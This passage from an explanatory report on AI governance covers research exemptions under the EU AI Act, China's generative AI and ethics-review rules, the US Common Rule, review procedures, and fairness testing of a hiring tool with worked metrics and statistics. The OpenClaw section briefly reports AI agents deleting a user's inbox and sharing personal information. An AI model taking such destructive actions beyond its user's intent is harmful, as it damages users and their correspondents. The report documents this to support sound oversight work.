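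His reading makes the two research exemptions compatible because one covers the period before any use and the other covers a small class of finished systems. Recital 25 of the EU AI Act, part of the explanatory text that guides interpretation, also supports his reading. It distinguishes scientific research from product-oriented research, which is exempt only until someone releases the result or puts it into service.

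However, nobody has settled what counts as science. Pistillo borrows a distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats laboratory work on less than a tonne of a substance a year differently from product development. By analogy, training a model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be science, while using a model to make the company's chips more efficient would be product development. He concedes that size is a poor guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is enormous and plainly scientific.

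Meszaros and colleagues find "sole purpose" just as troublesome. A university that buys a commercial lung-cancer system and uses it only for research does not qualify for the exemption, because the company did not develop the system solely for research. It is unclear whether a melanoma detector qualifies if its developers started building it for patients and then decided to use it only for research. Meszaros and colleagues also ask whether a research model loses its exemption retroactively when someone discovers that it could make money.

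Critics worry about this exemption for opposite reasons. Meszaros and colleagues fear that companies will label products as research and that the rule will burden honest researchers who work with industry. Kostov (2026) suggests that it may be too narrow to protect scientific freedom. Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, warn researchers not to assume they are exempt. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, reports that people affected by the rules have asked the Commission for clearer guidance on these exemptions.

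The dispute makes little difference for an in-house hiring tool, because an employer that acts on the shortlist is not using the tool solely for science, whatever it calls the project. Pistillo also cites a passage in the Act that exempts a company from the duties for general-purpose models when it uses its own model internally, but only if the use is not essential to a product or service for third parties and does not affect anyone's rights. That condition is close to the question of whom a system affects, and is a better guide than whether the software has been released outside the company.

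### China: services offered to the public

China's rules on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video, depend much more on who can use the service. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, applies them to services that provide such content to the public in mainland China. Companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are outside the measures. (China's 2026 measures on ethics review are a separate instrument.)

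A chatbot that helps the public write CVs would be covered. An employer that used the same model internally to write assessments of applicants, and rejected people based on them, would not be covered, because the applicants never receive a service. A hiring tool sold only to employers might or might not be covered. The law firm Ashurst has questioned whether "the public" includes business customers. A tool that only ranks people, without generating content, may not be generative AI.

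This line is easier for a developer to identify than the EU's. It suits a law that mainly regulates the content people see, but it is a poor guide to the programmer's duty because it can leave out the people who could be harmed most.

### The United States: research on people

The oldest system of mandatory ethical review in the United States covers research on human beings. The Common Rule (45 CFR part 46) requires an institutional review board to approve many such studies. It applies to research that a federal agency conducts or funds, and it defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

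The programmer's trial falls outside the rules on both counts, because she has no federal money and wants to know whether her product works, not to discover something about hiring in general. If a university team with a federal grant ran the same 80 applications through the same tool to publish the results, it would have to ask whether the study needed a board's approval. Some products face review under other rules. For example, the Food and Drug Administration can require a board's approval for a clinical study of a medical device, whoever funds the study.

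Even a large experiment can fall outside the Common Rule. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some cheerful or gloomy posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed what those users wrote. After the journal *PNAS* published the results in 2014, its editor noted that Facebook, as a private company, had not been required to follow the rule.

Extending the Common Rule to products would not solve the programmer's problem either. Under the rule, boards should not count among the risks of research the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could ask how she stored the 80 CVs, but the effects on the million applicants who came later would be largely outside its review.

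### How makers miss the moment

A project can keep the same label while the answers to the five questions change. Google kept the "beta" label on Gmail from 2004 to 2009, by which time tens of millions of people were using it. A genuine trial has an end date and a limit on who can join. Without these, "beta" is little more than a disclaimer that applicants rejected by the software will probably never read.

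An internal tool can spread without anyone deciding to release it. Suppose the programmer's employer lets her use her tool to sort applications for summer internships. A colleague borrows it for permanent jobs, and a subsidiary then asks for a copy. Each person has only shared a file with a co-worker, but the tool now affects people's careers. Someone has to be responsible for it and keep a list of where it is used.

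Customers can also put existing software to a new use. If a customer starts using a document summariser to rank CVs, the same code now informs a serious decision. The AI Act addresses this by classifying systems according to their intended purpose, though this helps only if somebody notices that the purpose has changed. The European Commission explains that a provider of a high-risk system must repeat its conformity assessment, the check against the Act's requirements, after a substantial change to the system or its purpose. Under Article 25, a customer who repurposes another company's system for a high-risk use can become its provider.

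### A weekend project with millions of users

OpenClaw is an AI agent that runs on its user's computer. It can manage email, control a web browser and take instructions through apps such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, started it as a weekend project in November 2025, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026). Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, reports that the prototype took him an hour.

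By early February 2026, the project had drawn two million visitors in one week. Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reports that in April the project claimed more than three million users. By late August, developers had made about 81,000 copies of its code on GitHub.

At first Steinberger was mostly risking his own inbox, and a formal review of an hour's work would have made no sense. The people who later installed OpenClaw chose to, although many may not have understood the risks. But an agent that handles email also affects everyone who writes to its user, who never agreed to its use. Some of its mistakes are hard to reverse. Khaleej Times reports that a security company saw such agents take a dozen potentially dangerous actions, including deleting an inbox and sharing personal information.

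Steinberger said that during the surge he handled legal and security work himself and came close to deleting the project. Neither Roytburg nor GitHub mentions an independent ethical review or a fairness test before the public began using the project. A reviewer could have asked which actions the agent should never take without its user's confirmation. A fairness test could have measured whether the agent mishandled messages more often when the sender was writing in a second language. The review was more urgent because OpenClaw had access to people's private accounts.

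The project later gained more maintainers and security training. The maintainers told GitHub that tighter restrictions brought complaints from users, while looser ones could lead to security incidents. People who correspond with those users also bear the risk, but they have no obvious place to complain.

Other people also built on OpenClaw. Moltbook, a separate project, was a social network for AI agents. Four days after its launch, its database was open to the internet, exposing 1.5 million access keys and more than 35,000 email addresses, according to TechRadar's *Here are the OpenClaw security risks you should know about*. A review of OpenClaw would probably not have caught this, because the fault lay in Moltbook's own set-up, so Moltbook's makers needed to do their own check. The entrepreneur Kris Marszalek advertised a version for people with no technical skills, who would be even less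 able to judge what they were agreeing to. The programmer Willison (2026) found that visitors could so far only reserve a username.

The AI Act would not apply to much of this. Open-source systems are generally exempt unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the Act's transparency rules. Private users do not have the duties the Act places on deployers, but an employer that used OpenClaw to sort job applications would.

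Steinberger could not have known in November that his project would become popular, and by February he had no time for a review. A maker can decide in advance what will trigger a review. For example, they could have an outsider examine the default permissions before they release a version that people can install without being able to read the code.

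## Carrying out the ethical review

An ethical review has six steps: sort the project by risk, prepare a file on it, choose reviewers, question the builders, decide, and set a date to review the project again. Organisations make different choices at each step, and a university, a company and a government have each published details of their choices.

Stanford University began its Ethics and Society Review in 2020. As Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explain in *ESR* (2021), the university's AI institute, Stanford HAI, releases no grant money until researchers complete the review. The review panel considers harm to society, which the boards that protect research subjects are not allowed to consider. Microsoft reviews its own AI products before releasing them.

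China has the most detailed legal rules on ethical review. Ten government departments adopted its measures on AI ethics review on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, and announced them on 3 April. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains an unofficial English translation. The measures cover research and development in China that may pose ethical risks, for example to human dignity, health or public order, so the duty to conduct a review can begin long before release. An employer's in-house hiring tool, which falls outside China's 2023 rules on public services, could therefore need a review during development.

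### Sorting projects by risk

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. That is about ten per working day, too many for any panel to consider each one fully. The company also carried out more than 450 reviews of what it calls Sensitive Uses. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes a specialist team that gives developers hands-on advice on high-impact and higher-risk uses.

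Builders can most easily decide whether a project needs ethical review because they already know the project, but a builder who sees no problem will exempt it from review. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how the EU's research programme added a second check. Applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues, and at the European Research Council, staff then checked proposals that seemed to raise none. Two or more outside experts screened the proposals that needed it, and serious cases went on to a deeper assessment.

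Stanford sorts projects only after reviewers have read them. Two panellists read every proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss those with the highest scores. This takes more time, but for 26 of 35 small grants in the first year, panellists raised issues that the researchers had not mentioned. The 26 included 18 of the 25 grants that the panel then passed without asking for a reply. If the researchers had sorted the projects themselves, many of these issues would probably have gone unnoticed.

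The Chinese measures provide a short route for projects whose risks are no greater than those of daily life, and for small changes to approved plans. Two committee members can handle these, but if either objects or has doubts, or the two disagree, the case goes to the full committee. Three kinds of project need a second review by government-organised experts after the committee has approved them:

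- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and apps that can influence public opinion or mobilise people;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at risk.

The experts have 30 days to report, and the committee then considers their opinion and makes the final decision. A project may skip this second review if it already needs government registration or approval that covers ethics.

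The hiring tool fits none of the three descriptions on the Chinese list, so it would probably need only the ordinary review, even though it can keep people out of work. EU law classes it as high-risk. The Chinese list applies more scrutiny to systems that can sway people's opinions.

That choice reflects a political aim. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the earlier draft as *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. In its introduction, CSET writes that reviewers must confirm that a technology does not endanger lives "or undermine the Communist Party-led social order". The final articles use the milder phrase "public order", but a committee could still reject a discussion app because it helps people criticise the government. Other countries could copy the procedure without that aim.

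### Preparing the file

Applicants in China submit a project plan, a risk assessment with plans for prevention and emergencies, and a signed promise to follow ethical rules. The plan has to cover funding, how the algorithm works, where the data come from, how the team will test the system, and the intended products and users, though much of this describes something that has not been built yet.

Stanford's statement can be as short as one page. Researchers first describe the risks to society as a whole, to groups within it and to people elsewhere in the world. They then explain how researchers in their field should address such risks and how their own design does so. The panel stressed the second part because early applicants had named possible problems and then argued that these problems were unlikely.

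*That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers mostly use the impact statements in grant applications to advertise benefits. They have an obvious reason to do so, because they are asking for money. But even willing builders find it hard to criticize their own projects. One Stanford engineer complained about having to "poke holes in your own story" and wanted specific questions, such as whether the system discriminates on a protected characteristic. The university's later template includes questions of this kind. According to Stanford HAI (2024), researchers now consider whose interests the project leaves out and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions.

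Software can also encourage builders to think about harm earlier, while they are still trying out an idea. For *Farsight*, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) first interviewed ten people at Google who built prototypes by writing instructions for a language model. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms at that stage, while three of the four experts did.

The team then built Farsight, which works inside the program where a developer writes the instructions. It finds news articles about past AI failures that resemble the project. A language model also suggests possible uses, the people each use would affect, and how it might harm them. The developer can edit or add to these suggestions. In a study with 42 prototype builders, participants were better at identifying harms on their own after using Farsight. They also thought more about end users and less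 about the model. However, the tool did not help them fix any of the problems they found.

#### An impact assessment for the hiring tool

An impact assessment is a written account, made before use, of whom a system may harm, how, and what its makers will do about it. Some laws require one. The programmer could write hers on a single page before she opens the free beta:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
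| Purpose | The tool reads job applications and proposes a shortlist. |
| Users | Employers who join the free beta. |
| People affected | Everyone who applies to those employers. Most will not know that the tool exists. |
| What it replaces | Recruiters who read every application. Nobody has measured how well they choose or whether they treat groups alike. |
| Benefit | Recruiters save about three minutes for each application they no longer read. |
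| Evidence so far | In a trial on 80 applications, the tool passed over 4 of 10 suitable people in group A and 7 of 10 in group B. The sample is too small to show whether the gap is real. |
| Harm: suitable people lose a chance of a job, perhaps more often in one group | The maker will run a fairness test on a larger sample, separately for each kind of job, before the beta opens. |
| Harm: the tool misreads unusual CVs, such as those with career breaks or foreign qualifications | The tool will pass any CV that it cannot read to a recruiter. The maker has not yet tested how often it misreads one without noticing. |
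| Harm: recruiters stop looking at rejected applications | Each employer must reread a random 2% of rejections and report mistakes. |
| Harm: several employers use the tool and all reject the same person | No remedy yet. The maker will look into this before she accepts a tenth employer. |
| Harm: someone steals or misuses the CVs | The maker encrypts them, and only the employer who received a CV can open it. |
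| What applicants can do | The job advertisement will mention the tool, and any applicant may ask for a person to read their application. |
| Who can stop it | The maker can switch the tool off for all employers within an hour. |
| Next review | Six months after the beta opens, or before any new kind of use. |

Most entries in the right-hand column commit her to something another person can check, unlike a promise to take fairness seriously. When a Stanford team designing a workplace stress sensor made that kind of promise about privacy, the panel sent the statement back and asked for specific design features.

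The programmer admits that she knows little about the recruiters her tool replaces and has no answer to repeated rejection, so reviewers can begin with these gaps.

### Choosing the reviewers

Internal reviewers understand the organisation's products and can obtain documents quickly, but they depend on the organisation for their salaries. External reviewers are freer to object, although they need more time to learn how the system works and may miss information they are not shown.

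China relies mainly on internal reviewers. Companies, universities and other organisations that do such work must set up their own ethics committees, with experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five members, drawn from the different fields, must attend each review meeting. Outside experts with no direct interest in the project may advise but not vote.

An organisation without a suitable committee can use a service centre, a specialised body that carries out reviews for others under government supervision. People with no institution, such as a programmer working alone in China, have to use one if the measures cover their project. The same centre cannot carry out both the first review and the second expert review of a project.

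The government is still building this system. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that a pilot programme began in May in selected regions and that its tasks include creating service centres. In August the industry ministry was organising reviews in several cities, according to Beijing News (2026). 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) explains that the measures also include a promise of more help with reviews for small firms, to reduce their costs.

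Stanford's reviewers work at the university but are not part of the project they review. The first panels included anthropologists, philosophers, doctors and computer scientists. Each proposal had one reader who knew its field and another who brought a different perspective. Reviewers wrote their first comments anonymously, since a professor may hesitate to criticise a colleague.

A review panel drawn from several disciplines is harder for builders to dismiss. Researchers interviewed for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of security and privacy conferences, suggested adding philosophers and sociologists to the conferences' ethics committees. But builders discount critics who seem to misunderstand their work, so at least one reviewer has to know the subject well.

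#### People whom the system affects

Neither Stanford's first panels nor the list of experts in the Chinese measures included people simply because a system would affect them. Bernstein and colleagues call the absence of community members an obvious limitation.

People affected by the product may notice problems that experts overlook. For example, someone who has applied for jobs after years of caring for a parent knows how a recruiter can misread a gap in a CV. But one job-seeker cannot represent all job-seekers, and a company can invite someone to a meeting mainly so it can say it consulted them. Paying these reviewers, giving them a vote and publishing their objections would make such token consultation harder.

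The programmer could consult an employment lawyer, a recruiter whose firm is not a customer, and a recently unemployed person who has applied for many jobs. A larger panel might be better, but these three can meet in an afternoon and would cover most of what she does not know.

### Questioning the builders

Early reviewers can still influence what the builders make. One Stanford researcher thought the panel's comments could have changed the project, but they concerned data the team had already collected. Reviewers who come in later can examine a real system instead of guessing how it will behave. Six of the 16 researchers interviewed at Stanford expected the review to influence their work but were at too early a stage to name a concrete change.

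For most products, the solution is to have both an early conversation and a later full review. An outsider could spend an hour with the programmer before she settles on her training data, while changes are still easy, and the panel could hold the full review before the beta. The first conversation would not have to be an approval, so she would remain free to experiment.

The Chinese measures require a committee to examine six matters. These matters are broad, but each raises practical questions about the hiring tool.

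| Matter | What the committee examines | A question for the programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Human well-being | Whether the project has social value and its benefits justify its risks | Do applicants gain anything, or only employers? |
| Fairness and justice | How the builders selected data and designed the system, and what they did to prevent bias and discrimination | Whose CVs did she use as examples of good applications? |
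| Control and reliability | Whether the system copes with unusual conditions and users can intervene | What happens to a CV with an unfamiliar layout? |
| Transparency | Whether the makers disclose the system's purpose, workings and risks | What will applicants learn about the tool? |
| Accountability | Whether records allow someone to trace what happened | Can an employer find out why the tool rejected someone last March? |
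| Privacy | How the builders protect personal data | Who can open the CVs after the employer fills the job? |

Zhu (2026) reports in *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* that Wei Yiming, who chairs an expert committee on technology ethics in China's industrial sector, wants measurable technical indicators for principles like these. Indicators would make decisions more consistent, but they could also encourage committees to skip whatever nobody can measure, such as whether a tool should exist.

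Good review questions help builders turn principles into design features. One Stanford team proposed AI tutors that would support teachers without replacing them. The panel asked what in the design would ensure this, and the researchers committed to building the system on the assumption that a teacher is in the room. The panel also saw that a tutor designed to keep students enrolled might focus on those likely to stay anyway and neglect those most at risk. The team agreed to work with specialists in educational equity throughout the project.

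The programmer's promise that employers will reread 2% of rejections deserves similar treatment. At the friend's firm, the tool would reject 132 of 160 applicants, 22 of them suitable. Two percent of 132 is about three applications, which would include 0.5 suitable applicants on average, so the firm could easily find no mistakes and conclude that the tool was working well. If it reread 30, it could expect to find five suitable applicants, and the work would take an hour and a half at three minutes each. The programmer was thinking of a million applications and had assumed that 2% was plenty, but the recruiter on the panel might spot the problem immediately.

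### Approving, changing or refusing

A Chinese committee can approve a project, approve it with changes or refuse it, and must give reasons for a refusal. It normally has 30 days to decide, with more time for complicated cases. Applicants who disagree can appeal within three working days, but the appeal goes to the same body that made the decision. The time limit partly addresses the concern that slow reviews keep useful products from the public, though a committee with too many cases may review each one less thoroughly to meet it.

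Organisations also have to decide whether reviewers can veto a project or only advise on it. Builders tend to speak more openly to an adviser, and an adviser's mistake cannot stop a good project. But builders can ignore advice when following it becomes expensive. Stanford's panel falls between the two. It makes a recommendation and the funder makes the final decision, but the funder does not release the money until the review is over.

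In the first year the panel asked all six teams with large grants, and ten of the 35 with small ones, to respond to its concerns. It eventually supported all 41 projects. Its members disagreed about how readily to recommend rejection, and the organisers wanted them to act as coaches more than gatekeepers. By late 2024, according to Stanford HAI, the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million. The institute still uses the review, and its *2026 Seed Grants* lists the panel's recommendation as one of seven selection criteria.

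An unbroken run of approvals could mean that the panel improved every weak project, or that it would have approved anything. The researchers' own reports somewhat support the first explanation. Of those who answered a survey, 58% said that the review had influenced their design, and all were willing to go through it again. The 58% figure is uncertain because the answers came from only 23 projects. *Ethics and society review*, the journal version of the study, gives a plausible range of 37% to 77%. In interviews, four of 16 researchers could name concrete changes, and one of their teams was considering making privacy its main research question.

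These are people's accounts of their own behaviour, and a few had applied for the grant because it included an ethical review. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that had no review. Still, 37% of the researchers whose projects passed without further questions said they would go through the process again only if they had to, which is relevant to whether review should be compulsory.

Companies can give their reviewers more direct power over a release. According to Google (2026), a forum in its DeepMind laboratory approves the release of new models. Microsoft has committed to pausing the development and deployment of an advanced model if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, as OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* records. But these companies both pay for the reviews and profit from the products. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviewers are from the number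 of reviews alone. The number of products they delayed, changed or stopped would be more informative.

The programmer has no funder or employer to restrain her, and she chose her reviewers herself. She could give the panel influence by agreeing in advance to send its full decision to every employer that buys the product. She could still reject the panel's advice, but those employers and their lawyers would know.

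Her panel would probably approve the beta with changes. It might require her to complete the fairness test first, have each employer reread at least 30 rejections for each vacancy, and measure how often the tool misreads unusual CVs. It would have reason to refuse altogether if she proposed to judge applicants' honesty from their photographs, because no condition would make that a sensible way to choose an employee.

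### Setting a date to look again

Reviewers approve a system in its current form and for the users they expect, so the Chinese measures require follow-up reviews. These generally take place at least once a year, and every six months for projects that needed the second expert review. Project leaders must also report changes in risk between reviews, and the committee can suspend or end an approved project.

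A fixed review date is easy to enforce, but a trigger for review responds faster when a product suddenly changes. IT Brief UK reports that Microsoft is moving towards continuous oversight of AI agents because their risks can change as they interact with users and other systems. The programmer's assessment combines a fixed date with a trigger, so if a customer wants to use the tool for promotions in the second month, the panel meets then instead of waiting until the sixth.

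### How reviews fail

An ethical review that comes too late is more likely to change how the work is described than how it is done. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) traced what happened to papers after reviewers at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, flagged an ethical concern. It found 446 papers that had been rejected or withdrawn and later appeared in a new version. Of these, 217 showed no visible change in response to the concern, and another 153 mainly had changes in wording. Only 76, or 17%, had changes in methods or procedures, such as removing people's names from the data or adding a safety test.

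By the time reviewers see a paper, the authors have usually collected their data and finished most of their experiments. The count leaves out projects that authors abandoned because of a flag, and some flags may have been mistaken, so 17% may understate the good the reviews did. Still, a company can recognise the same pattern in its own records. If a review led only to a longer privacy notice and a new warning in the manual, it probably came after the important decisions.

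People tend to break promises to reviewers who cannot refuse approval or who soon lose their influence. Nishi and colleagues also read 25 review histories in full and found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, but dropped the concessions after a rejection. They could then submit the paper elsewhere, to reviewers who might never hear of the problem. One participant in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. Nishi and colleagues propose that authors disclose earlier ethical concerns when they resubmit. The programmer could likewise be required to disclose any earlier refusal to a new panel, so that she could not simply try panels until one approved. Inside a company, the warning sign of unkept promises is a list of conditions that still have no completion date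 when the product goes on sale.

The third failure occurs when reviewers examine only the form that the builders filled in. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, warn that some researchers already treat ethics approval as a box to tick before they can start work. Forms completed with this attitude contain sentences that would fit almost any product, and they describe each risk as unlikely or already under control.

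Organisations can check for this by counting how often reviewers find a risk that the builders left out. At Stanford, reviewers found one in about three-quarters of the small grants. A count near zero over dozens of projects would suggest that the reviewers had only checked whether the form was complete. To avoid this, the programmer's panel could run a few difficult CVs through the tool and write down their concerns before reading her assessment.

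## Testing for unequal treatment before release

The programmer's panel would approve her beta only once she had finished a fairness test. She will find plenty of research on how to run one, but little that she can use as it stands. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, classified 95 studies and found that the field concentrates on methods and algorithms and seldom works with industry. de Souza Santos and colleagues list eight steps that researchers recommend, from defining what fairness requires to monitoring the system after release. For a tool that sorts people, the work before release comes to seven:

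1. Name the decision, and the harm that a wrong decision does.
2. Choose the groups to compare.
3. Choose a measure that captures the harm.
4. Get data, including each person's group.
5. Decide what result would block the release, before seeing any results.
6. Compute the measure for each group.
7. Report how much of the result could be chance.

The hiring tool decides whether a recruiter reads an application, so its worst mistake is to hide a suitable applicant. The groups the programmer compares should include those that the law protects. Under the 1978 US guidelines on employee selection (EEOC, 2024), employers should keep records by sex and for Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and white applicants. Other laws cover age and disability. The programmer can also compare groups that no law mentions. Her panel worried about career breaks and foreign qualifications, which she can identify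 from the CVs without asking anyone a personal question.

### Four measures and the harm each one suits

The usual measures come from the four outcomes of a yes/no prediction: true positives (TP), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN). Precision, also called positive predictive value (PPV), is the share of shortlisted people who can do the job.

| Measure | Formula | Group A in the trial | Group B in the trial |
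|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | (TP + FP) / everyone | 20% | 15% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | FP / (FP + TN) | 7% | 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | FN / (FN + TP) | 40% | 70% |
| Precision (PPV) | TP / (TP + FP) | 75% | 50% |

A tool meets one of these standards when the figure is the same for both groups. Equal selection rates are the only standard she can check without knowing who could do the job, so they are useful when nobody can judge suitability or when past judgements were unfair. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers this standard well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify for predicting crime. A tool can still produce equal selection rates while choosing capable people from one group and picking at random from the other.

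Equal false positive rates matter most when a positive result hurts someone, as when software flags a person for a fraud investigation. Amsterdam had to choose a fairness measure when it tested such software on welfare applications. In hiring, equal false negative rates matter more.

Precision matters to whoever acts on the result. If three-quarters of the people shortlisted from group A can do the job but only half of those from group B can, recruiters may notice and start to trust the shortlist less for group B candidates.

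### Why the measures conflict

A tool usually cannot meet all of these standards at once. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of its applicants who can do the job. The tool finds p × (1 − FNR) of the group as true positives. For every true positive, the shortlist also contains (1 − PPV) / PPV false positives, and these all come from the 1 − p who cannot do the job. The false positive rate is therefore:

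FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova published this equation to show that if precision is equal but base rates differ, at least one of the two error rates must differ too. Suppose 30% of applicants in group A and 20% in group B can do the job, and the tool has a precision of 60% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
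| Able to do the job | 300 | 200 |
| Able, and on the shortlist | 180 | 120 |
| Unable, but on the shortlist | 120 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 120 / 700 = 17.1% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
| Selection rate | 30% | 20% |

The impact ratio is 0.67, so this tool would fall below the 80% threshold even though it is equally precise for both groups and misses the same share of suitable people in each. The programmer could raise group B's false positive rate to 17.1% to match group A's. The shortlist would then include about 137 unsuitable people from group B, and precision for that group would fall to 47%.

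This arithmetic explains a dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims held. Because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a program whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups would have to have different error rates for each.

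She also calculated how those errors can affect sentences. Suppose a high-risk rating always adds the same amount of time to a sentence. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average added time then differs between groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the rating adds a year and the gap is 20 percentage points, the difference is 2.4 months. This seems a strong reason to prioritize error rates when a score leads to punishment, whatever the score's precision.

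Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They set three conditions. First, scores must be accurate as probabilities within each group, so that, for example, 70% of the people who score 0.7 are positive cases. Second, positive cases must receive the same average score in both groups. Third, negative cases must as well. A method can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates, and it can come close to meeting all three only if it is close to one of those situations. The proof applies to human judges as well as software, so an employer cannot avoid the conflict by returning the decision to recruiters.

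However, this conflict depends on the groups having different base rates, and the recorded rates may be wrong. The COMPAS figures count new arrests, so if police watch one group more closely, part of the gap between 51% and 39% reflects policing. In hiring, a recruiter who underrates group B will record too few of its members as suitable, and if the tool also rejects the suitable people he overlooked, they will not count as false negatives. In the programmer's trial, a quarter of each group could do the job. Because these base rates are equal, the conflict would not explain why the tool missed 70% of suitable people in one group and 40% in the other, if a larger test confirmed that gap.

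### Getting data and group labels

The test needs applications like those the tool will receive, for each kind of job. Employers who plan to join the beta could supply past applications. The programmer also has to find out which applicants were suitable. The employers' old hiring decisions are the cheapest guide, but if the test treats them as correct, the tool will get a better score for repeating old mistakes. It would be better to have recruiters judge the applications afresh, without seeing names or the tool's shortlist. At three minutes each, judging 2,000 applications from each of two groups would take 200 hours and cost $10,000 at $50 an hour.

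She then needs to know which groups each applicant belongs to. The most reliable way is to ask applicants, explain why, and keep their answers from the tool and the recruiters. Many people will not answer (only 40% gave their race in the pymetrics data), and those who do may not be representative of all applicants.

#### Inferring race from a surname and an address

When nobody has asked people their race, a tester can estimate it from other details. The best-known American method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which lenders and their regulators have used because the law generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending. It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts those figures for where the person lives.

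Suppose that 70% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 30% to group A. Her neighbourhood is home to one in 40,000 of the country's group B and one in 10,000 of its group A. The probability that she belongs to group B is then:

(0.7 / 40,000) / (0.7 / 40,000 + 0.3 / 10,000) = 37%

One method guesses a person's group from their surname and address. A surname may suggest group B, for example, until the address changes the guess to group A. The method will be wrong about many individuals, and those mistakes tend to hide a gap between groups. Suppose the true selection rates are 20% for group A and 15% for group B, the groups are the same size, and the method mislabels a fifth of each group as the other. The selection rate will be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 15% = 19% among people labeled group A, and 16% among those labeled group B. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.84, so a tool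 that should have failed the 80% threshold passes.

Some applicants will have stated their race, so the programmer can check the method's guesses against their answers, estimate its error rate, and correct for it. If the method puts a fifth of each group in the wrong group, the measured gap is only 60% of the true one, so a measured gap of 3 points implies a real gap of 5. This correction assumes that the method errs at random. But it will often misplace members of group B who live mostly among group A, and their CVs may differ from those of the rest of group B. An estimate like this can justify a closer look at a tool, but it is weak evidence that the tool is fair.

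### Setting the threshold in advance

Before she runs any tests, the programmer should give her panel a written list of the results that would block the release. For each kind of job, she might require that the share of suitable people the tool misses differ by no more than 10 percentage points between the two groups, and that the impact ratio be at least 0.8. She might also require the tool to miss no more suitable people in group B than the recruiters it replaces. The panel may think 10 points is too generous, but it should debate the limit before anyone knows which limits the tool would meet.

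The plan also has to cover an unclear result. If she agrees to hold the tool back only when the test proves that a gap exists, a smaller test is easier to pass because it is less likely to detect one. A careless vendor could test 40 people and truthfully report no statistically significant difference. Agreeing to release the tool only when the test has ruled out a serious gap gives her a reason to collect more data.

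The stricter rule, which requires her to show that the impact ratio is above 0.8 even after allowing for chance, needs a large sample. If the tool shortlists 20% of both groups, she needs about 1,260 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. If the true ratio is 0.9, she needs about 4,800 per group. That is reasonable for a product that will screen a million people, but unreasonable for the friend's firm, which has 160 applicants.

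### How much could be chance

The trial shortlisted 8 of 40 people from group A and 6 of 40 from group B. To see how far luck could have moved the ratio of 0.75, a tester calculates a 95% confidence interval, using a method whose range would include the true ratio in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. A ratio cannot fall below zero but can rise without limit, so the calculation uses its natural logarithm (ln):

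standard error of ln(ratio) = √(1/8 − 1/40 + 1/6 − 1/40) = 0.492

interval = 0.75 × e^(±1.96 × 0.492) = 0.29 to 1.97

From this trial, the tool could therefore be shortlisting people from group B less than a third as often as people from group A, or almost twice as often. The trial also found a 30-point gap in false negative rates, but with only ten suitable people in each group, the true gap could be anywhere from about 72 points against group B to 12 points in its favour.

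The number of people needed depends on the size of the gap. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 15%, the usual formula gives:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 comes from the 95% standard of proof and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Detecting a gap takes fewer people than measuring it, though, as the intervals show if the rates stay at 20% and 15%:

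| People per group | 95% interval for a ratio of 0.75 |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.29 to 1.97 |
| 900 | 0.61 to 0.92 |
| 2,000 | 0.65 to 0.86 |
| 10,000 | 0.71 to 0.80 |

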